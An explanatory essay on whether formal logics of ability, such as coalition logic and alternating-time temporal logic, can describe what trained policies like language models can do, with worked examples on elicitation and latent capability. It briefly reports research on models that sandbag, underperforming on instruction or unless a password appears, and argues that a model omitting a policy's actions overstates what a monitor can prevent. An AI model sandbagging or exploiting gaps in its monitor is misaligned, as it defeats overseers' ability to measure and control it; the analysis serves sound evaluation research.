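# Can formal logics of ability capture what a learned policy is able to do?

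## What a formal logic of ability and a trained policy are

A logic of ability is a formal language for stating what an agent, or a group of agents, can bring about. Philosophers built the first ones to analyse the word "can". Around 2000, computer scientists developed their own to specify that one part of a system can keep some property true whatever the other parts do. A trained policy is a rule that a neural network has learned from data for responding to inputs. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Developers and regulators act on claims about what these models can do, so a logic that fixed the meaning of those claims would be useful. Logics of ability seem the natural candidates, but each starts from a list of the actions open to each agent, and a neural network comes without such a list. Whether these logics apply to trained policies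 depends on what, if anything, can replace that list.

### Abilities in a game with listed moves

*Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) gives the example of a carriage on a round track with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. Two robots can each push the carriage or wait. They push equally hard in opposite directions, so the carriage stays put when both push or both wait. It moves one position clockwise when only robot 1 pushes, and one position anticlockwise when only robot 2 does.

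Robot 1 cannot keep the carriage at position 0 by itself. If it waits, robot 2 may push, and if it pushes, robot 2 may wait, and either way the carriage moves. The two robots together can easily keep it there. Robot 1 alone can do something weaker. Starting from position 0, it can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2. Robot 2 can then at most make the carriage go back and forth between 0 and 2.

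Roughly, an agent in these logics can ensure an outcome if it has some way of acting under which the outcome holds whatever everyone else does. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every situation the agent may meet, and a coalition is a group of agents whose joint choices count together, like the two robots. An agent needs only one working strategy to have an ability, even if it is not at all inclined to use that strategy. For example, a robot that has never pushed still has every ability that pushing would give it.

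*The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020) traces this family of logics back to Brown's modal logic of ability and to Belnap and Perloff's logics of "seeing to it that". Pauly's coalition logic, which covers a single round of play, and alternating-time temporal logic, which covers many rounds, came later and independently of each other.

An agent's repertoire in a given state is the set of actions it may choose from, and whoever defines the game specifies it. Jamroga's games include a function that assigns each agent a non-empty set of actions in each state. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) instead assigns each player a number of moves in each state, at least one. In the paper's first example, a process controls a variable that starts out false. While the variable is false, the process can leave it alone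 or make it true. Once it is true, the process can only leave it alone. Repertoires can therefore differ from state to state, but reasoning within the logic takes them as given, so it cannot reveal an action that the game's definition left out.

That is reasonable for the systems these authors had in mind. Alur and colleagues separate the system's choices from those of its environment, and an engineer who designs a controller knows which choices she has left open. Current work takes the same approach even when it involves language models. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), a language model proposes simple strategies for the agents in a game, and a conventional checking program tests whether each one works. The game and its moves are given in advance, and the paper does not examine the language model's own repertoire.

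### What a trained policy is

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case relevant here, in which a neural network computes the rule. The network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, determine the policy.

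For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network scores every token in its vocabulary. A short program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text. The cycle then repeats. The usual conversion raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every token has a probability above zero. Some sampling methods then discard the unlikely tokens, and others always take the most likely one. The choice of method is separate from the network's weights.

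The prompt is the text that the network starts from. The network is usually surrounded by other software, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. This code builds prompts, calls external tools and keeps track of earlier steps. They define an agentic language model as the language model plus its harness, and they point out that the combination may have a capacity that the bare model lacks. In one of their examples, models that had failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi played reasonably once they were given explicit steps for reasoning and verification. So "what can it do?" can be a question about the model or about the whole system. When it is about the model, the prompt wording, the sampling method and the tools are background conditions, meaning everything around the model that testers hold fixed.

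Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a modest amount of selected data. Unlike a change in background conditions, it changes the weights and therefore, strictly speaking, produces a new policy. Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools or small amounts of training that bring out what a model can do. Testers need it because, according to *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), different ways of prompting, steering or fine-tuning can expose different fractions of a model's latent behaviour.

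In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues introduced the trick of adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports how one OpenAI model of the time scored on a set of arithmetic word problems with different prompts. The model solved 17.7% of the problems with no added sentence, 57.5% with "Let's think", 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", and 82.0% with a longer sentence found by an automated search over prompts. The weights were the same throughout. Anyone who had tested the model before that search would have underestimated its best score, and nothing suggests that 82.0% was the ceiling either.

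Many current models write out steps without being asked, so this gap now appears on harder questions. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measured how well models do when they must answer immediately. GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes.

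There are also latent capabilities, which a model has but does not show under ordinary use. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, responded to one set of vague requests with a clarifying question only 1.6% of the time, and that adding a single instruction raised this to 38.4%. The paper calls the ability "suppressed rather than absent". The evidence is stronger for part of this ability than for all of it, because prompting made the model ask more readily but did not make each question more informative.

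### The adding model

An invented example, the adding model, illustrates the difficulty. It is a language model with fixed weights that adds far worse than today's models. When asked plainly for the sum of two two-digit numbers, it gives the right answer 20% of the time. When the prompt also asks for written steps, it is right 95% of the time. When told to answer wrongly, it never gives the right answer in testing, although the chance is tiny rather than zero because the model gives every token some probability.

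Can the adding model add two-digit numbers?

I think most people would say there is a better case for "yes" than for "no". The case for "no" is that someone who types in a sum and relies on the reply will be wrong four times out of five.

The possible totals run from 20 to 198, so a blind guess would be right about once in 179 tries. The model's 20% success rate on the plain question is far above that. Its 95% success rate when asked for steps comes from the same weights, so the model already has whatever it needs for adding when the question is plain, apart from the request for steps.

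On a strict reading of the ability logics, ability means having a way of acting that guarantees the result. The adding model then cannot add under any of the three prompts, because 95% is not a guarantee. On a lenient reading, any nonzero probability of success is enough. Since every token has some probability, the model can then write any text short enough for it to produce, including the right answer to every sum and the first scene of *Hamlet*, so the claim that it can add is uninformative. One could also attribute the ability to the user, who chose the prompt, and say that a person with the adding model can get sums done.

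Few people would conclude that the third prompt, an instruction to answer wrongly, had removed the model's ability to add. But the zero score is not evidence that the model can still add either, since a model that replied "7" to everything would also score zero. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies real models that underperform when instructed to, with their weights unchanged, and others fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contains a password.

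### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about false beliefs because she did not follow the wording of the question, even if she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues give a parallel for language models, which may assign the higher probability to the correct completion even when they cannot reply in the format a test requires.

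*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that a failure counts against a model's competence only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model's having the capacity. The possible explanations it mentions include extra demands of the task and limits on computation. Having to answer at once, with no room for intermediate work, would explain most of the adding model's plain failures, and the 95% score supports that explanation, so by this rule those failures would not count against its competence. Without that second score, the claim that the model has a hidden competence would be a guess, and a tester who freely allowed such guesses could never find that a model lacked anything. Even with the score, one could instead describe the model as competent at adding in writing and poor at adding without it, just as some people can do long multiplication on paper but not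 in their heads.

Success can also mislead. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on matched pairs of problems, each a chain of statements about what is in front of or behind what. On the longest chains, it answered 73.1% of the problems correctly but solved both problems in only 56.8% of the pairs. In about a third of the pairs it solved only one, which is hard to reconcile with a firm grasp of the relation. The adding model's invented 95% is also consistent with getting 23 + 34 right and 34 + 23 wrong.

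### General and specific ability

Philosophers also distinguish specific from general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) explains the distinction with a trained tennis player. When she is standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has the specific ability to serve, because she is in a position to do it right then. When she is miles from the court without a racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general one, because she is still equipped to serve in suitable circumstances. Philosophers disagree about which is more basic. Some take specific ability to be general ability plus an opportunity, while others take general ability to be specific ability across a range of circumstances.

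The same entry has an answer to the *Hamlet* reading. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, in a thin sense, but she had no control over it, and many philosophers recognise a second sense of ability that requires control. A positive probability for every token gives the adding model at most the thin sense. (The entry also reserves the word "ability" for agents, and whether a language model is an agent is a matter of dispute. Ordinary talk about what models can do leaves that open.)

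The comparison with the player only partly fits the adding model. If the model's weights are like her training and the request for written steps is like her racquet, then the model has the general ability to add but lacks the specific one when it is asked plainly. But a player without a racquet cannot serve, while the model can produce the words that the plain prompt lacks. It gives some probability to starting its reply with written steps even when nobody asks for them, so it may be more like a player who has the racquet in her hand and seldom swings it. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing which actions are open to the model when the question is plain. This is easy to know for Jamroga's robots, because their actions are listed and "push" is one of them.

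## Ability as having a choice that guarantees an outcome

Two examples from the philosopher Anthony Kenny count against the view that ability is simply a kind of possibility. On that view, a person can do something whenever it is possible for her to do it, given certain facts about her and her surroundings, so a logic of ability would not need a list of actions. The usual way to handle Kenny's examples is to analyse ability in terms of choices.

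### Kenny's darts player and card picker

In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, Kenny (1976) thought that abilities do not obey the same formal rules as possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the two examples behind this view. In one, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime. He did it, so it was possible, but he could not repeat it because he lacks the ability to hit the bull. In the other, someone has a pack of cards lying face down. If asked for a card that is red or black, she can pick one, since any card will do. If asked for a red card, or for a black one, she can only guess.

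Logicians write ◇A for "A is possible". In possible-worlds semantics, a possible world is a complete way things could be, and ◇A is true at a world when A is true in at least one world accessible from it. The accessible worlds are those that keep the relevant facts fixed.

The darts player is a counterexample to A → ◇A, the principle that whatever happens is possible. This principle holds only if every world is accessible from itself. K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, does not require this, so a defender of the possibility view can answer this first example by adopting K.

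The card picker is a counterexample to ◇(R ∨ B) → (◇R ∨ ◇B), where R stands for "she picks a red card", B for "she picks a black card" and ∨ for "or". Here a retreat to K is no help, because the principle follows from the meaning of ◇ alone:

1. Suppose that ◇(R ∨ B) is true at some world *w*.
2. Then there is a world *v*, accessible from *w*, where R ∨ B is true.
3. An "or" statement is true at a single world only if one of its halves is true there. So R is true at *v*, or B is.
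4. If R is true at *v*, then ◇R is true at *w*. If B is true at *v*, then ◇B is true at *w*.
5. Either way, ◇R ∨ ◇B is true at *w*.

None of these steps depends on which worlds are accessible. If ability were possibility, the card picker would be able to pick red on request or able to pick black on request, but she can do neither. Kenny concluded that "ability is not any kind of possibility".

One reply to the examples is that "can" has two meanings, as with the roll of a fair die. *Ability and Possibility* holds that accidental success is enough on the weaker reading, so the darts player can hit the bull after all. The paper also argues that the standard framework can express the stronger reading, provided that conversational context restricts more than the facts held fixed. That may be right about English, but the simple version of the possibility view still fails for the stronger reading,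 which is the one that matters to someone about to rely on a system.

### Some option, all of whose outcomes satisfy A

In *On the logic of ability* (1988), Brown repaired this by replacing accessible worlds with clusters of worlds. One can think of a cluster as all the ways things might turn out if the agent took a certain option. "She can bring it about that A" is true at a world if A is true at every world in some relevant cluster. This definition uses two quantifiers where ◇ used one, because it requires that some option lead to A in every outcome.

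For the darts player, the cluster for throwing at the board contains a few worlds where he hits the bull and far more where he misses. The actual world may be one of the hits, but A is not true throughout the cluster, so he lacks the ability. For the card picker, there is one cluster for each card she might point to. She does not know what is on the other side, and each cluster contains worlds where that card is red and worlds where it is black. "Red or black" is true throughout every cluster, but neither "red" nor "black" is true throughout any. The five-step proof now fails at the third step, because one half of the "or" statement is true at each world in a cluster, but not the same half at every world.

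In *Week 2*, a set of seminar notes on ability, Mandelkern (2024) points out that this is closer to ordinary modal logic than it looks. One can read Brown's "can" as ◇□A, where □ means "necessarily". Each operator obeys the usual rules, but the combination does not obey the rules for ◇. Formally, one adds a dummy world for each cluster and makes exactly the worlds in that cluster accessible from it.

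In Brown's logic, the "relevant" clusters are those that correspond to actions open to the agent. He explains that I am able to bring about A if there is "an action open to me" that would assure A. Which abilities an agent has therefore depends heavily on how the model specifies the open actions. Suppose the darts player's options include ones as specific as "release the dart at exactly this angle and speed". If his arm can move that way at all, some such option hits the bull every time, so by Brown's definition even a hopeless player is able to hit it. The definition blocks Kenny's example only if the options are things like "aim as well as I can and throw".

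Mandelkern raises a different problem, about the word "can't". If "can" means that some option guarantees success, then "can't" means only that no option does. A darts player who often hits the bull but has no throw that is certain to hit it would count as unable to hit it. Similarly, someone who is about to draw a card and wins if it is a club has no option that guarantees a win, but it would be odd for her to say "I can't win". Speakers seem to use "can" for reliable success and "can't" for reliable failure, so neither word fits the cases in between.

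This gap matters for a trained policy. On Brown's definition, "The model cannot write working malware" can be true even if the model succeeds nine times out of ten, so the claim is too easily true to be reassuring. To rule the malware out, one has to deny that the model has any option with even one outcome in which it succeeds. Brown's logic also has an operator for this weaker kind of ability, which *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012), an unsigned student essay, glosses as "might bring it about". But in this sense a language model might bring about almost any text, including *Hamlet*, so the denial is nearly always false.

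### A game model, and the card case inside it

Brown's clusters show that an option has several possible outcomes, but not why. Often the reason is that other agents are acting too. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, observed that a model with a separate accessibility relation for each agent represents the agents in isolation. It contains the states that agent 1 may bring about and those that agent 2 may bring about, but not what happens if both act at once. He therefore associated every state with a game in which the players' simultaneous actions together determine the next state.

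In the version that Jamroga uses, a game model has six parts:

- a finite, non-empty set of agents, Agt;
- a non-empty set of states;
- a non-empty set of actions;
- a function *d* that gives each agent *a*, in each state *q*, a repertoire *d*(*a*, *q*), which is a non-empty set of actions;
- a transition function *o* that gives exactly one next state for each state and each combination of actions from the agents' repertoires;
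- a labelling that fixes which basic statements are true in which states.

In the carriage game, *d* gives both robots the repertoire {push, wait} in all three positions. The outcome *o*(position 0, push, wait) is position 1, because only robot 1 is pushing, and *o*(position 0, push, push) is position 0. The repertoires, like the states, are an input to the model.

Kenny's card example can be modeled as a game with two cards, one red and one black. The picker points to the left or right card. The deck is a second player whose "action" is the order of the cards.

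| Picker's choice | Red card on the left | Red card on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Point to the left card | red | black |
| Point to the right card | black | red |

The picker can ensure an outcome if some row has that outcome in every cell. Every card is red or black, so she can ensure "red or black". Neither row is all red or all black, so she cannot ensure either colour on its own.

Reading the table by columns instead shows that, whichever order the cards are in, some choice gets the red one. This doesn't help the picker, who has to point before she learns the order. *First-Order Coalition Logic* (Catta, Galimullin and Murano, 2025) notes that Pauly's logic and alternating-time temporal logic both fix the order of the quantifiers as "there is a choice such that, for all responses". The paper's own logic allows the quantifiers in any order, so it can express the reading by columns too.

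Treating the deck as a player also matters. If the modeller instead makes the order of the cards part of the state, then pointing left guarantees red in the state where the red card is on the left, and the model gives the picker an ability that Kenny rightly denied her. She lacks this ability because she cannot tell the two states apart, which is why later logics require uniform strategies. The definitions here assume perfect information, meaning every agent always knows the current state.

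### Coalition Logic and its axioms

Pauly's Coalition Logic adds one kind of formula to propositional logic, ⟨A⟩φ, which means that the coalition A can ensure that the statement φ is true in the next state. The formula is true at a state *q* if A's members have a combination of actions that makes φ true in the next state, whatever actions the other agents take. Each agent's action must come from its repertoire at *q*, so whether ⟨A⟩φ is true depends on the other agents' repertoires as well as those of A's members.

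Propositional logic, the five principles below and one further rule are enough to derive every formula that is true in all such games. The rule is that if φ and ψ are provably equivalent, so are ⟨A⟩φ and ⟨A⟩ψ. In the table, ⊥ is a contradiction, ⊤ is a trivial truth, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∅ is the empty coalition.

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | ¬⟨A⟩⊥ | No coalition can ensure a contradiction. |
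| Safety | ⟨A⟩⊤ | Every coalition can ensure what is trivially true. |
| Monotonicity | ⟨A⟩(φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨A⟩φ | A coalition that can ensure two things together can ensure the first. |
| Maximality | ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ → ⟨Agt⟩φ | If φ's being false is not inevitable, all the agents together can ensure φ. |
| Superadditivity | (⟨A⟩φ ∧ ⟨B⟩ψ) → ⟨A ∪ B⟩(φ ∧ ψ), if A and B share no members | Separate coalitions can pool what they can ensure. |

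Liveness holds because every combination of actions leads to some state, and no state makes a contradiction true. Safety holds because no repertoire is empty, so every coalition has something to do. Maximality depends on what the empty coalition can ensure. It has no choices to make, so it ensures exactly what will happen whatever anyone does. If the empty coalition cannot ensure ¬φ, then some combination of everyone's actions leads to φ, and the agents can agree on that combination.

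Superadditivity is the principle that if coalition A can ensure φ, coalition B can ensure ψ, and they have no members in common, then together they can ensure both φ and ψ. A has a joint action that guarantees φ whatever outsiders do, including B's members, and B has one that guarantees ψ in the same way, so both outcomes hold when the coalitions act at the same time. If the coalitions shared a member, the combined plan might require that agent to do two things at once. For example, Robot 1 can ensure that it pushes and can ensure that it waits, but it cannot ensure both.

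A coalition loses no abilities when new members join, because the newcomers can ensure ⊤ and so, by superadditivity, the larger coalition can ensure everything the smaller one could. Coalitions with no members in common can never ensure opposite outcomes. If A could ensure φ and B could ensure ¬φ, then together they could ensure φ ∧ ¬φ, which liveness forbids. So if a monitor can ensure that a file stays unread in the next step, the agent it monitors cannot ensure that the file gets read in that step.

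The converse is false. When the carriage is at position 0, robot 1 cannot ensure that it stays there, and robot 2 cannot ensure that it leaves, because robot 1 may copy robot 2's action. So even when an agent cannot ensure an outcome, the other agents may be unable to prevent it.

The principle Kenny disputes holds in one special case, when all the agents act together. Each combination of their actions leads to a single next state, and if "red or black" is true in that state, then one of the two colours is. The picker and the deck together can therefore ensure red. Similarly, a model with the picker as the only player would count her as able to pick red or able to pick black. Kenny's verdict that she has neither ability therefore requires that something outside her control affects the outcome.

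The student essay contains an objection to monotonicity. Susan, a good shot, is standing with a gun in front of Tim, the last Tasmanian tiger. She can bring it about that the species is extinct. The species is extinct only if every tiger other than Tim is dead, so by monotonicity she can bring it about that every tiger other than Tim is dead. But she can do nothing about the other tigers, because they are already dead.

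The objection is a good one if ⟨A⟩φ is supposed to mean that A makes φ true. In Coalition Logic it means only that A has a choice after which φ is true, so every coalition, including the empty one, can "ensure" that the other tigers are dead. According to Jamroga, the "seeing to it that" logics of Belnap and Perloff add the condition that an agent sees to φ only if φ was not already settled when the agent made its choice. Under this condition, Susan does not see to the deaths of the other tigers. Logics of blame need a condition of this sort. Coalition Logic lacks one, so its formulas are not claims about who is responsible.

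Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, object to the game models themselves. Suppose that a room contains two people and one chair, which only one of them can sit in at a time. Each has an action that ensures she sits, but the pair cannot ensure that both sit, so superadditivity fails. Li and Ju reject a possible reply, that the real actions are attempts to sit, which both people can make at once. They argue that this makes the idea of an available action meaningless, because people can always try anything together. It also leaves the result of two simultaneous attempts uncertain, although the transition function is supposed to give exactly one next state.

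Their own logic keeps liveness and monotonicity but drops safety, superadditivity and the assumption that everyone's actions together have a unique result. This fits more situations but weakens the meaning of "ensure". The first person ensures that they sit only in the sense that nothing the second can do at the same time prevents it. The guarantee doesn't cover the case where the second takes the chair instead. Two programs that need exclusive access to the same file are in a similar position.

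Li and Ju are also unusually explicit about what "available" means. A joint action is available in a state if it has at least one outcome there, even if the agents don't know it is available, don't want to perform it, or would break a law by doing so. This definition makes the repertoire depend on the outcome function, so it leaves open where the repertoire comes from. The function has to specify which states could follow every conceivable joint action, and an action the modeller has not thought of still has no entry.

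### Many rounds

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends Coalition Logic from one round to any number of rounds. In ATL, an agent's strategy is a function from histories to actions, where a history is the finite sequence of states so far. If a history ends in state *q*, the strategy must pick an action from the agent's repertoire at *q*. The strategy set of a coalition A, written Σ, contains all the strategies that A may use.

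Once A's members have chosen a strategy from Σ, the other agents may still do anything that their repertoires allow, so many paths, or infinite sequences of states, are possible. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at *q* if Σ contains a strategy for A such that γ is true on every path that can arise from *q* while A follows it. Here γ is a statement about a path:

- Xφ: φ is true in the next state.
- Gφ: φ is true now and in every later state.
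- Fφ: φ is true now or in some later state.
- φ U ψ: ψ is true at some point, and φ is true in every state before it.

Coalition Logic's ⟨A⟩φ is the same as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ. Robot 1's ability to keep the carriage away from position 1 is written ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬pos1, which is true at position 0. But ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F pos1 is false there, because whatever strategy robot 1 follows, there is a path on which robot 2 makes the same move as robot 1 in every round and the carriage never leaves position 0.

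The action set enters ATL through Σ, since each strategy must draw its actions from the repertoires. But the modeller also decides which functions count as strategies. Jamroga compares strategies that depend on the whole history with memoryless ones, which depend only on the current state. A robot might, for example, be able to go from its base either to clean or to make a delivery, and then come back. With memory, it can ensure that both jobs eventually get done, but a memoryless robot with the same repertoires must make the same choice every time it is at the base, so one job never gets done.

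This difference shows up only for combined goals such as "clean at some point and deliver at some point", which need a richer language, ATL*. Jamroga proves that in basic ATL, where each temporal operator comes directly after a coalition, memory makes no difference to which formulas are true. ATL* is the relevant language for a language-model agent, which may lose track of earlier steps when its software trims the text.

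### Chaining guarantees and chaining probabilities

Guaranteed abilities combine over time. Suppose that A can ensure φ in the next state, and that in every state where φ is true A can ensure ψ in the state after that. Then A can ensure ψ in two rounds. It takes the first action, arrives in a φ-state whatever the others do, looks up the action that works from there, and takes it. Nothing prevents A from adding a third step or a thousandth. ATL has a law with the same structure:

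⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ

A coalition can ensure that φ eventually becomes true if and only if φ is already true or the coalition can ensure that it will still have this ability in the next state. An engineer can therefore verify a long plan one step at a time.

A guarantee is a demanding standard for a system that draws its words at random. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski, 2025) gives as an example an ATL formula for the claim that an autonomous taxi can drive so that nobody ever dies. No real taxi has a strategy that ensures this on every conceivable path. The paper uses probabilistic ATL, which it credits to Chen and Lu and which replaces the guarantee with a probability threshold.

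In a probabilistic game, the transition function gives each possible next state a probability. Once all the agents have strategies, every statement about the path has a probability too. A can ensure γ with probability at least *p* if A has a strategy under which the probability of γ is at least *p*, whatever strategies the others follow. Ensuring γ with probability 1 is still slightly weaker than guaranteeing it. A coin tossed forever comes up heads at some point with probability 1, but an endless run of tails is one of the possible paths.

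If "can" means succeeding with at least a certain probability, an agent may be able to do each step of a task but not the whole task. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.95 if the earlier steps went well, and one failure ruins the task. The agent can then do each step once the earlier ones are done. It can also do two steps in a row, since 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, but not three, since 0.95³ ≈ 0.857.

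The chance of success falls to about 0.60 for ten steps and about 0.006 for a hundred. To complete a hundred steps with probability 0.9, the agent would need a success rate of about 0.9989 on each step.

A nested formula can hide how the overall chance of success falls as steps accumulate. If A succeeds at each step with probability 0.95, then A can ensure, with probability at least 0.9, a state in which A can ensure, with probability at least 0.9, a further state, and so on. This formula remains true for any number of steps because it applies the threshold afresh at each one. The claim that A reaches the end with probability at least 0.9 is a different formula, and it is false for three or more steps. Testing an agent's skills separately and counting the passes checks something like the nested formula.

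Superadditivity weakens in a similar way. If two separate coalitions can each ensure an outcome with probability 0.95, together they can ensure both outcomes with probability at least 0.90, since in the worst case their failures never coincide. With three such coalitions, the lower bound is 0.85.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a failure is final and that 0.95 is the probability of success in the agent's particular state. Real systems often violate both assumptions. If the agent can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 0.9975 and all three succeed with probability about 0.9925. Success rates from tests are also usually averages over many cases. The adding model's 95% could mean that it has a 95% chance on every sum, or that it is nearly always right on most sums and nearly always wrong on a few. In the second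 case, it can add 23 and 34 at almost any threshold if that sum is one it nearly always gets right, and at hardly any if it is one it nearly always gets wrong.

Thresholds do give sensible results for Kenny's examples. With a fair shuffle, each card is red with probability 0.5. At any threshold above 0.5, the picker can pick "red or black" but can't pick either colour on request, as Kenny wanted. However, the model now needs a probability for each order of the deck, while the plain game needed only a list of the orders.

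The problem with "can't" remains. A darts player who hits the bull 60% of the time falls short of the 0.9 threshold, but "she can't hit the bull" still sounds wrong. For "the model can't do this" to be reassuring, a developer needs a second, much lower threshold, so that "can't" means, for example, that no strategy succeeds even 1% of the time. That claim covers every strategy in Σ, so its reliability depends on how well Σ is specified.

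Here too the options come from outside. Jamroga and colleagues' definition of the system includes a function, which they call a "repertoire", that gives each agent a non-empty collection of choices in each of its own states.

### What a missing action does

None of these logics can reveal an action that the game's definition left out. Formulas in the first-order logic of Catta and colleagues can name particular actions, but the names come from a vocabulary fixed beforehand, and the game's actions must be exactly those in that vocabulary.

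Such an omission can understate what one agent can ensure and overstate what the others can. Suppose we add the forgotten action to that agent's repertoire and change nothing else. The agent can still ensure every outcome it could before, because it keeps its old strategies and the other agents have no new replies. It may also be able to ensure new ones. Without its cooperation, the other agents can't ensure anything new, and they may lose some outcomes because their strategies now have to work against one more possible move.

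In the carriage game, robot 1 could keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2. Suppose robot 2 has a third action, a hard push that moves the carriage anticlockwise even while robot 1 is pushing. Robot 2 can then move the carriage from position 0 to position 2 and, with a hard push, on to position 1. Waiting at position 2 would not help robot 1 either, so it can no longer guarantee that the carriage stays away from position 1, although nothing about robot 1 has changed.

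If we replace robot 2 with a trained policy and robot 1 with a monitoring program, a model that omits an action the policy can take makes the policy seem less able than it is. It also makes the monitor seem able to prevent things that it cannot.

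## Knowing which choice to make and being able to compute it

Even a complete list of actions can make an agent look more capable than it is. The agent may lack the information to choose the right action, or it may have that information but be unable to work out the choice. Logicians have dealt with missing knowledge by limiting which strategies count, and some have tried to do the same for limited computing power.

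### Why anyone can open a safe

Jamroga describes a bank vault whose code a guard sets every morning. A robber later enters a code. The right code opens the vault and a wrong one sets off the alarm. The code in the example is a single binary digit, but Jamroga suggests that a realistic one would have about 20, which gives roughly a million possible codes.

In perfect-information ATL, a strategy may depend on the full state of the game, which includes the code. The robber therefore has a strategy of entering 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if it is 1. Under this strategy, the vault opens on every possible path, so ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true. The same would hold for a code of any length, and for anyone who can press the keys, because some code opens the vault.

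Adding a knowledge operator to the language doesn't help. Let Kφ mean that the robber knows φ, which is true when φ holds in every state he cannot tell apart from the actual one. By the definition above, he can open the vault in all of those states, so K⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is also true, and on this account he knows that he can open the vault.

### Uniform strategies

The usual remedy starts with a relation *q* ~ *q*′ for each agent, which holds when the states *q* and *q*′ look the same to that agent. The agent must have the same options in both states, since otherwise it could use the difference to tell them apart.

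A strategy *s* is uniform if it prescribes the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. For a memoryless agent, this means that if *q* ~ *q*′, then *s*(*q*) = *s*(*q*′). For an agent that remembers everything it has observed, the situations are histories, and two histories look the same to the agent if they have the same length and their states look the same to it at every position.

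The robber's strategy of entering whatever the code is is not uniform, because states with different codes look the same to him. A uniform strategy commits him to one code, and the guard may set another. So before the guard sets the code, the robber has no uniform strategy that guarantees access.

Once the guard has set the code to 0, however, requiring a uniform strategy is not enough to get the right verdict. "Enter 0" is uniform and opens the vault from the actual state. An observer who knows the code could truthfully say that the robber has a working strategy, even though the robber does not know which one it is.

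### Knowing that and knowing which

In another of Jamroga's examples, a doctor has a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases. Each disease has its own treatment, and a blood test would identify the disease. Before the test, the doctor knows that one of the treatments will work, but not which one. Philosophers call the knowledge she has *de dicto* and the knowledge she lacks *de re*.

The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. The doctor knows that some strategy works if, for every state she cannot rule out, there is a uniform strategy that succeeds from that state. She knows which strategy works if a single uniform strategy succeeds from every state she cannot rule out.

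Jamroga therefore distinguishes four readings of "the agent can ensure γ", each of which implies the ones above it in the table. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici give the same list in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*.

| Reading | What it requires | The robber, once the code is set |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect-information ATL | Some strategy succeeds, uniform or not | can open the vault |
| Objective ability | Some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state | can open the vault |
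| Knowing that a strategy exists | From each state the agent cannot rule out, some uniform strategy succeeds | can open the vault |
| Subjective ability, or know-how | One uniform strategy succeeds from every state the agent cannot rule out | cannot open the vault |

Only know-how matches the ordinary verdict on the robber. It also matches Kenny's verdict on the card picker, even when the order of the cards is part of the state. Bulling and colleagues consider it the closest to everyday usage, especially for people, but they think objective ability captures something important about machines. For example, a device that always enters 0 will open today's vault whether or not anything inside it represents the code.

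For a coalition, one also has to decide whose knowledge counts. In another of Jamroga's examples, a company wants to know how to enter a market, and two experts can each recognise a different market condition. At one point, neither expert alone can identify a strategy that is sure to succeed, but they can if they pool what they know.

*Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* (Tao and Zhang, 2025) uses a similar definition for self-driving cars in a one-round game. An agent has an ability if one of its actions leads to the outcome in every state consistent with its "cognition". Sensors can fail, so cognition may wrongly exclude the actual state, and the car may then have an "ability" that is based on this mistake.

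### A law that fails

The computer scientist Robert Moore, whose work Jamroga summarises, noticed that being able to do something doesn't require knowing the whole plan in advance. For example, an author can truthfully promise to finish a book this month without knowing every word she will type. Moore therefore defines an agent as able to achieve φ if there is an action that she knows will result in φ, or one that she knows will put her in a position where she is able to achieve φ.

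Perfect-information ATL has a law of much the same form, the one that allows an engineer to check a long plan one step at a time:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ

If ability means know-how, this law fails in both directions.

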